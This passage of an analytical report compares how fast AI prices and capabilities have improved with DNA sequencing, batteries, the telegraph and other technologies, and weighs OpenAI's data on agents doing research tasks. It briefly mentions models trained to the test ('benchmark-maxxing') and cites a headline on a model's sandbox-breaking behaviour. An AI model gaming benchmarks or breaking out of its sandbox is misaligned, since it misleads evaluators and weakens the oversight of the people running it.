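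Their main example starts on 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released a model in its o3 series (o3-mini, judging by the date) that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The economist Tabarrok (2026) highlights the same two models in a blog post, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The price in this example fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

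Part of the reason is that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but only 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until rivals catch up and engineers find cheaper methods.

The average of 13 therefore depends on the mix of new and old levels. Suppose the price of each level falls 64-fold in its first year, 16-fold in its second and 4-fold in its third. The average fall is 16-fold a year in a study that covers all three years, but 32-fold in one that covers only the first two, even though prices fell in the same way. Since AI keeps producing new levels, researchers always have plenty of new ones to include.

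Epoch finds that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than the prices of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These multiples are ratios of how often the prices halve. AI's price falls 13-fold a year, so it halves 3.7 times a year. On Epoch's figures, batteries therefore took nearly five years to halve in price and electricity almost fifteen.

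The chart in *The Epoch Brief* covers AI (2021 to 2026), sequencing (2001 to 2022), batteries (1991 to 2024), computing (1940 to 2001) and electricity (1892 to 1973). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing and electricity series end long before the present, and that Epoch extrapolated AI prices before 2023 from its shorter series and outside research. Roodman and Bye also describe the evidence going back to November 2021 as coarser. The results should count as three years of detailed data, although Roodman and Bye's summary refers to five years.

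The early end dates probably favor the earlier technologies, if they matter at all. Electricity became more expensive in many countries after the oil crisis of 1973, so ending the data there leaves out those price increases. Gundlach and colleagues use a hardware trend in which the cost of a given level of performance from AI chips falls by 30% a year, slightly slower than computing's average from 1940 to 2001.

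The small reference class is a more serious limitation. Four technologies are too few to establish the newsletter's claim that AI has become cheaper faster than any transformative technology "in history". Roodman and Bye are more careful, calling AI's rates "unmatched by any of our reference technologies". Drugs can be transformative too. In the United States, the price of a dose of penicillin fell from about $20 in July 1943 to 55 cents in 1946, or about 3.3-fold a year. That is slower than AI's fall, but faster than the long-run average for anything on Epoch's list.

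### Tokens, thresholds and short series

Other researchers' estimates of how fast AI prices have fallen range from no decline to 900-fold a year. Most of the variation comes from a few choices of method.

Epoch AI's earlier study, from 2025, measured how fast the price per token fell for models that reached a given benchmark score. It estimated that the price fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the estimate was 40-fold a year.

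The 900-fold figure is based on only four models, which matched or beat GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond between May and December 2024, with prices from $7.50 down to 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted price falls 53-fold in seven months, which becomes nearly 900-fold when extended to a full year. Without the last of the four, Microsoft's small Phi 4, the price fell from $7.50 to $2.19 in 134 days, equivalent to about 29-fold a year. Epoch itself warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not persist.

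At the other end, the 9-fold estimate is based on the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo already cost only $2 per million tokens when the series began, and the series ran for 19 months instead of seven.

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted

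log(cost) = *a* + *b* · log-odds(score) + *c* · time

so that *c* measures how quickly the cost changes for models with the same score. They restricted the main analysis to models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, costs fell by the following factors.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
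| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Epoch's later average of 13 is inside the interval for mathematics and just above the one for science. The software estimate is so uncertain that costs may not have fallen at all. This gap matters because software is one of the most valuable uses of AI and Epoch's five benchmarks don't cover it.

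Gundlach and colleagues also find that the rate at which costs fall depends on the level of performance. Costs fell only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band of GPQA scores, compared with 31-fold in the highest. Models reached the highest scores most recently, so this fits Epoch's finding that prices fall fastest at first. The same data can therefore produce a rate close to that of transistors or one far above any in history, depending on which level is measured.

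They say their estimates are lower mainly because they count the cost of extra tokens, cover many more models, and leave out AI's earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch's 2026 estimate also counts the cost per question, so only the last two differences could help explain the remaining gap.

A model that is cheap to run may still be expensive if it is often wrong. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

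cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

Cost-of-pass is the average cost of getting one correct answer, so a model that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents. Gundlach and colleagues report that it fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH-500, and 3.2-fold a year on another, AIME 2024. The first rate is more than seven times the second, even though both sets are mathematics. The measure also assumes that the user can recognize a correct answer, which is easier in mathematics than in most work.

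### Looking at the whole market

Fixed-performance prices track the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. Many customers don't buy that model, so economists also use hedonic regression, which estimates how much of each product's price reflects its quality and then how prices have changed for products of equal quality. Statistical agencies use it for goods that keep improving, such as computers.

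*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds such an index from the price of a completed task, calculated as a model's posted price multiplied by the output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The central estimate is that the pooled index rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. It is therefore unclear whether the price rose or fell, and even the largest fall in the interval is less than threefold a year.

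The index's result is a good reason to doubt that the average customer's bill for a given task has fallen 13-fold a year, but a much weaker reason to doubt Epoch's figure for the cheapest model. The index's main weakness is that it applies token counts from August 2026 to the previous 16 months. If an update during that time let a model answer with half as many tokens, the index would miss the saving. It also covers only a little over a year.

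Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices per token have halved every 1.10 years for models in the economy tier of the market and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Prices therefore fell by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year, similar to the rates for sequencing and transistors. But these figures don't hold performance fixed, because an economy model from 2026 is far better than one from 2022. Similarly, the price of a new laptop has changed much less than the price of a calculation.

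In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis study OpenRouter, a marketplace through which firms buy access to many models, and find that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. According to passages from their article in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German newsletter post, the fall took place within two years, which would be about 32-fold a year. Yet the average price that firms paid per token stayed fairly stable, because they used the savings to move to better models.

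The article compares this price drop with long-distance phone calls, which became about 90% cheaper in the 15 years after deregulation, and with Moore's law, under which the cost of computing fell about a hundredfold a decade. Prices therefore fell by a factor of about 1.17 a year for calls and 1.58 a year for computing. Both comparisons use long-run averages for the older technology but only two years of data for AI.

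### Subsidized prices and answers people have to check

A lower price doesn't always mean that a technology costs less to produce. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, pointed out that investors let AI companies run large losses, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes a similar distinction between price and production cost.

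A subsidy can explain a continuing fall in price only if the subsidy keeps growing. Suppose a company charges 20% more than its running costs at first, and half its running costs three years later. That change alone would cut its price by a factor of 2.4. If the price fell 13-fold a year, it would fall about 2,200-fold over the three years, so the company's running costs must have fallen more than 900-fold, or almost tenfold a year.

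Prices for models that anyone can download offer a partial check. Many firms compete to run these models, and MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that competition should push the lowest price close to the cost of serving one more request. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year among downloadable models and 5.3-fold among all models. They attribute the difference, a factor of about 1.15, to competition reducing profits. They attribute a further factor of 1.4 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of about 3.2 to better algorithms.

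DeepSeek, a low-price provider, reported a theoretical daily revenue of $562,027 and a profit equal to 545% of its running costs, according to a discussion of *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* on the forum LessWrong. These figures ignore discounts and assume that everyone paid for DeepSeek's more expensive model, so its true margin was lower. Even so, the report suggests that a provider can charge low prices without losing money on each answer. AI companies can still lose money overall because training is expensive.

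Training to the test, which can also inflate ECI scores, is harder to rule out. A small, cheap model can do well on popular benchmarks without matching an older, larger model at other work. Hindustan Times notes that Epoch's report discusses this practice, which it calls "benchmark-maxxing". Earlier technologies were harder to tailor to a test. Nobody can make a lamp that gives more light only when it is being measured, though some carmakers have built cars that pollute less during emissions tests.

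Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, writing as Mira, argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checking software and the person who approves the result. Suppose an AI answer costs 30 cents and an employee spends $2 worth of time checking it. A 725-fold fall in the price of the answer reduces the total from $2.30 to just over $2, a saving of 13%. Similarly, when genome sequencing became cheaper, a doctor still had to interpret the genome. These other costs greatly affect how much the price fall is worth, though not how fast the technology became cheaper.

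### AI against the best years of earlier technologies

Epoch compares AI's first few years of commercial use with periods of 21 to 81 years for the other technologies. Long periods include slow years, so it would be fairer to compare AI with the fastest few years of each technology.

Of these technologies, DNA sequencing had by far the fastest period of falling prices. Microprocessor prices fell fastest in the late 1990s, when they dropped by more than half each year, adjusted for quality, according to *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2008). Solar modules became about 80% cheaper between 2008 and 2012. BloombergNEF's 2018 survey put the price of battery packs, mostly for electric cars, at $577 per kilowatt-hour in 2014 and $214 in 2017. The cost of light from LEDs fell about tenfold per decade.

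| Technology | Period | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Epoch's average | About three years to 2026 | 13 |
| AI, mathematics (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024–November 2025 | 11.7 |
| DNA sequencing, per genome | October 2007–October 2010 | 6.3 |
| AI, science (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024–November 2025 | 5.3 |
| Penicillin | 1943–1946 | 3.3 |
| Microprocessors | Late 1990s | More than 2 |
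| Solar panels | 2008–2012 | 1.5 |
| Battery packs | 2014–2017 | 1.4 |
| LED lighting | A typical decade | 1.3 |

Every AI estimate in the table is far above the rates that chips, solar panels, batteries and lighting reached in their best years. The choice of method would have to distort AI's rate severely to reverse that result. However, the slowest AI price series, such as the 1.7-fold fall for low GPQA scores, would not exceed the rate for microprocessors.

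Whether AI prices have fallen faster than sequencing costs depends on the estimate and the length of the period. Over three years, Epoch's average implies a fall of about 2,200-fold for AI, nine times the 246-fold fall for sequencing. But Gundlach and colleagues studied only 19 months, and over a similar period, the 18 months after October 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 46-fold, or 13-fold a year. That rate equals Epoch's average for AI and exceeds both of Gundlach and colleagues' central estimates in the table.

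Comparing sequencing's best 18 months with an average for AI favours sequencing. The price of a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, compared with 21-fold for the cost of a genome in the first year of the new machines. From two years after the start, the AI price still falls faster, at about 4.7-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold a year for a genome between October 2009 and October 2012.

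Epoch's claim therefore holds in this comparison for periods of about three years, if its estimates are right. AI's lead over sequencing is much smaller than "four times faster" suggests, and may disappear over shorter periods. The claim also applies only to tests of mathematics, science and games. Nobody has yet measured the price of software work or other long tasks well enough to say whether it has fallen as quickly.

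AI's price record is too short to compare with sequencing's full 21 years. If AI prices fell 13-fold a year for three years and then 1.8-fold a year for the next 18, the average fall over the whole period would be about 2.4-fold a year, not far above sequencing's 1.8.

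## Sudden jumps compared with jumps in earlier technologies

Jumps in technologies that have no unit in common can be compared by how many years of ordinary progress each one equals. For example, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold in the year after October 2007, which would have taken about five years at sequencing's long-run average rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied this method to cases ranging from the pyramids to the atomic bomb. No generative model since GPT-4 comes near the largest jumps in that collection. The best candidates, OpenAI's first reasoning models, equalled between a few months and four years of earlier progress, while the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic equalled more than 2,000 years.

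### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with choosing a metric. A researcher could judge a cotton gin, for example, by how much cotton it cleans per minute in a laboratory, how much a worker cleans with it in a day, or what the cleaning costs. The researcher then looks up the best value known at each date and makes the following calculation for each new record.

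1. Work out the earlier rate of progress, using only records from before the advance. The rate can be a fixed amount a year or a fixed percentage a year, whichever fits better.
2. Divide the gain since the last record by that rate, which gives the years of earlier progress it represents.
3. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.
4. Call the result a discontinuity if it is at least ten years, and a large one if it is at least a hundred.

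Suppose a metric has been rising by two units a year and the last record, set five years ago, was 600. A new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of schedule. Because the years since the last record are subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost progress in one day has no discontinuity.

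The method needs at least two earlier records to calculate a rate of progress. When progress speeds up, the researchers keep the existing trend after one fast advance, but usually start a new, steeper one after two in a row.

Many earlier trends are too short or erratic to extrapolate reliably, so a new record that departs from the projected trend is not very surprising. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges, by eye and without a statistical test, that it clearly departed from an established trend.

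The assumed shape of the trend can matter enormously. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against steady or exponential growth in the size of Royal Navy ships, it was about 400 years early. But the navy's ships had been growing along an ever-steeper curve that pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (Infinite ships did not arrive. By many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger one.)

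### The largest jumps on record

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, or 38 by the count on the project's main page. Ten events were robustly equivalent to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one metric, and five more were robustly equivalent to between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events beat a trend by ten years or more, but the trends were too unclear for the result to mean much. Grace warns that the data are somewhat unreliable, though she would be surprised if better data added more than three events to the group of ten or removed more than three from it.

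Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship, which took about nine days at the record speed. The first transatlantic cable sent a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, about 25 words, which would have taken roughly four hours at the same pace. At the rate ships had been getting faster, that improvement would have taken 2,085 years. The cable failed after six weeks, and the next working cable, in 1866, added the equivalent of another 1,335 years of progress at the earlier rate.

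The size of this jump depends on measuring a short message. The telegraph sent six words an hour, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have reached London sooner by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) also looked at how much information people could send multiplied by how far they could send it, and found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. (According to a later note, the analysis contains errors that probably do not affect this conclusion.) The telegraph therefore made short messages much faster without causing an unusual jump in the overall capacity of communications.

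Nuclear weapons had the largest robust jump for which the project gives a figure. Explosives had previously taken about a thousand years to double twice in power for their weight, from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts used the detailed series and estimated that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the old pace. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the bombs cost so much.

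Progress in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, sped up after a sudden jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it from around 30 degrees above absolute zero to more than 90, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a sudden jump. She calls this a quick observation that still needs checking.

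Earlier AI had no jump of this kind. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest's earlier results. AI Impacts checked the error rate in three forms, including a logarithmic one, and AlexNet was less than ten years ahead in each. But the earlier trend covered only two years.

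Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. This share is at best a loose upper limit for similar trends, not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

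The absence of such a jump from the ECI also means little, because a jump was unlikely at the rates found in the study. The trends in the study averaged one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, which implies a chance of about 0.3% over the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. About 1.4% of new records in the study were large, robust discontinuities, and at that rate, the 17 ECI records after GPT-4 would have about a 21% chance of including one. The two estimates differ because AI records come every few weeks, while many of the older trends went decades without a new record.

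### The first reasoning models

The ECI's clearest candidate for a jump came in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set a record of 130.0 in June, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 just 84 days later. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year. The calculation is

(136.64 − 130.00) ÷ 6 = 1.1 years of progress

1.1 − 0.23 years elapsed = about 0.9 years ahead of schedule

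AI Impacts' rules, however, measure a jump against the rate of progress before it. Epoch's rate of 6 points a year doesn't fit those rules because its trend line runs to February 2025 and so includes models released after o1-mini. Using only the earlier records, the top score rose from GPT-4's 126.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in 464 days, or 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's jump equaled 2.2 years of progress, and the model arrived two years early.

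The scores are uncertain too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed at 130 by definition, but the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0. The table shows how many years ahead of schedule o1-mini was under each assumption.

| Earlier rate | o1-mini at 133.0 | o1-mini at 136.6 | o1-mini at 138.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 points a year | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

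GPT-4's interval matters more because the earlier rate is measured from GPT-4. If GPT-4's score was 120.8, the bottom of its interval, the frontier had been rising by 7.3 points a year and o1-mini was about eight months early. If it was 130.1, the top, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The earlier rate would then be zero or slightly negative, and any improvement would count as infinitely many years of progress.

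Starting the trend at Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 avoids relying on GPT-4. The rate then rises to 11.4 points a year, and o1-mini's lead shrinks to about four months.

o1-mini would probably not pass the robustness test. When it was released, Epoch AI's 90% band for the next non-reasoning record ran from about 127 to 138, and o1-mini's score was high but within that band. The full o1 model, released in December, scored 142.7, well above the top of the band, which was then 139. If o1-mini and o1 count as one advance, the frontier rose 12.7 points in 180 days, which put it 1.6 years ahead of a trend of 6 points a year, or 3.7 years ahead of a trend of 3 points a year. Either figure is a real departure from the trend, but less than half the smallest jump that AI Impacts would report.

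To be ten years ahead even at the slower rate, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161, which no model reached until April 2026.

The reasoning models do resemble the superconductors in one way, since a steeper trend followed the jump in both cases. But Grace's observation about changes in growth rate can't explain this, because it concerns jumps of at least ten years.

### Claude Fable 5.2

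The jump in the ECI record in November 2026 was smaller. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Online Tech Tips' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), 67 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174. Epoch's line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and at that rate a five-point gain would take a little over four months, so Fable 5.2 came about two months early.

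It would have been slightly late if its score were three points lower, which is within the usual margin of error, and nearly five months early if its score were three points higher.

Fable 5.2 is also about five months ahead of Epoch's trend line, but GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, was already about three months ahead. AI Impacts' method counts only what each model adds to the previous record, so most of the five months counts toward Astra's jump.

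Comparing a model with its own predecessor, rather than with the best model already available, would give a bigger jump. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index. But Astra only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so OpenAI's large improvement did not raise the top score on that index.

### Percentages and single skills

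Scores on a single test can make an advance look much more sudden than it was. Suppose the best score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in two years, and a new model scores 50% a year later. At the earlier rate of one percentage point a year, the 46-point gain would have taken 46 years, so the new model is 45 years early. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for the S-shape of test scores, it is only about eight years early. The model would be a discontinuity on the percentage scale but not on the log-odds scale, even though its answers are the same. It would be easy to make the same mistake with ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose from 30.2% to 62.7% in six weeks.

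A large improvement can also look small in percentage points. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's result that Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gain is 8.3 points, but Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities. A Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of the Firefox browser. However, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

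These results are compatible because they concern different skills and compare the model with different predecessors. But someone could select the doubling to argue for a jump, or everyday use to argue for continuity.

A broad index such as the ECI is likely to be smoother than the skills it combines. In AI Impacts' data, the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. A generative model could have made a large jump in one skill, such as writing working code, while the index rose only slightly. The finding for o1 is about general capability as the ECI measures it, so it doesn't rule out sharper jumps in mathematics or programming.

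### Why ten years is a high bar for AI

A scale that goes back only to March 2023 can in principle show a ten-year jump, because the method compares an advance with the earlier rate of progress, and a short series can have a rate. In practice, a jump that large is almost impossible. The best ECI score rose by about 48 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. If one company had made that entire gain overnight, it would have been worth eight years of progress at 6 points a year, too few for AI Impacts to report. At 3 points a year, it would have been worth 16 years.

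Measuring a jump by the years of earlier progress it equals sets a higher standard for technologies that were already improving quickly. Light in Britain became cheaper by about 4% a year over two centuries, so a lamp that cut the cost of light by a third would have been a ten-year jump. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year, so a ten-year jump would require the price to fall by a factor of almost 140 billion at once. The telegraph's jump was so large by this measure partly because ships had improved so little.

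The size of a jump in years is therefore a good measure of how much an advance would have surprised someone following the trend, but it doesn't reliably show how much the advance changed what people could do. A technology with no discontinuities may still be progressing faster than any other.

Small steps can also add up to a large departure from an old trend. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the best ECI score rose 44 points in about 2.4 years, and no single model contributed more than a fraction of that rise. At the earlier rate of 3 points a year, the rise would have taken almost 15 years, so by November 2026 the frontier was about 12 years ahead of the mid-2024 trend. Measured against a rate of 6 points a year, it was about five years ahead.

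The land speed record went through a similar change when drivers began to use jet engines. According to AI Impacts, the record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year and then rose by 164 miles per hour a year, about ninety times as fast. Yet no single run was ten years ahead of the trend across all records, because each new record followed so soon after the last. AI Impacts did find jumps of 12 to 25 years when it split the history of records into several shorter trends.

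### Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT

For most people, the sudden change came in 2022, with the releases of Stable Diffusion in August and ChatGPT in November. Epoch's current ECI data begin in 2023, so they can't show whether either release was a jump in capability. Their history suggests that the two systems mainly changed who could use generative models.

The technology behind ChatGPT was not new when it launched. OpenAI said at the time that it had built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. In Epoch AI's longer but less reliable series, GPT-3.5 dates to the spring of that year, more than seven months before ChatGPT. Developers could also pay to use related models in their own software before ChatGPT's launch. If there was a sudden advance in capability, it came in spring 2022 according to this series, but the scores from before 2023 are too uncertain to measure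 its size.

ChatGPT added training for conversation, which made the model easier to direct and more useful to ordinary users. It also added a free web page where anyone could type a question, which brought several years of gradual progress, going back to GPT-1 in 2018, to the public all at once.

Something similar happened with aeroplanes. Grace notes that ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew it non-stop in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the fastest liner. For carrying a military payload, their flight was a jump of 351 years of progress. Planes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. A plane with enough range but only the speed of the Wright brothers' first would have been about six years ahead of the ships.

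The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could probably have opened a free chat page some months earlier, whereas no engineer in 1910 could have given a plane enough range to cross the ocean. The timing of ChatGPT is therefore better evidence of a company's decision than of when the technology became good enough.

Users of Stable Diffusion could modify it and run it at home without paying for each image, while OpenAI was still admitting people to the slightly older DALL-E 2 from a waiting list. Running it at home required a technical advance, because the model works on a compressed version of the picture, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. Its pictures were not clearly better than DALL-E 2's. Stable Diffusion may well have been a jump in capability if the metric is the best picture a home computer can make from a description, but probably not if it is the best picture any computer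 can make.

Ease of use can matter a great deal without appearing in a measure of performance. AI Impacts expected penicillin to have caused a discontinuity in syphilis treatment but found none in US cases or deaths. As far as Grace could tell from a brief look at the research, penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug when patients took their treatment. But it was far less unpleasant to take, so in practice more patients were likely to be treated.

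The jump in access cannot be measured in years of earlier progress, because there was almost no earlier progress to compare it with. Before August 2022, almost no one could run a leading image generator at home. AI Impacts also avoids obscure metrics constructed to contain a discontinuity. The number of people able to use a leading chatbot free of charge is not obscure, but it comes close to being such a metric. Counts of how many people used these systems, and how often, allow a better comparison with earlier technologies.

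## Use and output in practice compared with earlier technologies

User counts measure how many people have tried a technology, but not what they get done with it. OpenAI has begun to publish figures on both for its own researchers. Their work is a good place to check whether fast progress on tests carries over to real jobs, because the tests mostly cover programming, mathematics and science.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

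OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, described how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them in the course of their work. OpenAI published a second report with the same main title on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). In the second report, OpenAI estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own.

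| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it almost tripled. These figures are estimates because, according to the September report, an AI classifier judges both whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI then leaves out the tasks whose outcome is unclear. METR, by contrast, times people on most of its tasks.

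The September report also shows that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

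These differences mean that the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose a team delegates equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks. At the rates above, 52% succeed. If the team then delegates three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the success rate rises to 65.5% with the same agent. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. The average could also understate any improvement, since the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before.

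Use has grown much faster than success. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day. People don't keep using tools this much if they find them useless, but these figures measure research inputs, not output.

Some of the better evidence that AI agents help in practice comes from routine troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Staff say that agents are very good at fixing such problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements to its systems.

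Agents have contributed fewer ideas. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas they identified, and said AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

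Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder trial. In two case studies, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with thousands of dollars of computing and six days to write their own papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of trying something new.

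This evidence covers only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents failed at choosing what to pursue and when to abandon an approach, and OpenAI's success rates for delegated tasks barely measure those skills.

### Naam's case against the test trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that data like OpenAI's show AI is far less capable than the well-known charts suggest. He puts the 80% time horizon for real work inside the companies at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI.

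Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's real figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. For OpenAI, the extrapolated horizon is nearly nine hours. He estimates that the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is more than a hundred times too long. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trends predict.

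There are good reasons to expect some gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks have results that a computer can score, and they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

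The best reply to Naam distinguishes how long the horizons are from how fast they grow. Experts can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times METR measures. Dividing the 33-fold gap by ten to allow for this leaves a factor of 3.3, or fewer than two doublings. If horizons double every four months, real work would then be only about seven months behind the tests. Even the full 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months.

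*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this distinction, though it is not a reply to Naam. It reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The available data were not enough to test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could also affect the doubling time.

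Naam anticipates the reply about levels, so his claim about slower growth matters more. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If a typical task takes a person about 2.8 hours in the shorter group and about 5.7 hours in the longer group (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges), then METR's type of curve, drawn through both points, gives these horizons.

| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
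|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% reliability, the horizon on real tasks doubled about as fast as horizons in METR's tests, which have doubled every four months recently and every seven months over the longer run. At 80% it barely moved. So Naam appears to be right about dependable work, while the pace seen in tests does appear in work that agents get right about half the time. (The 80% estimates are weaker, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.)

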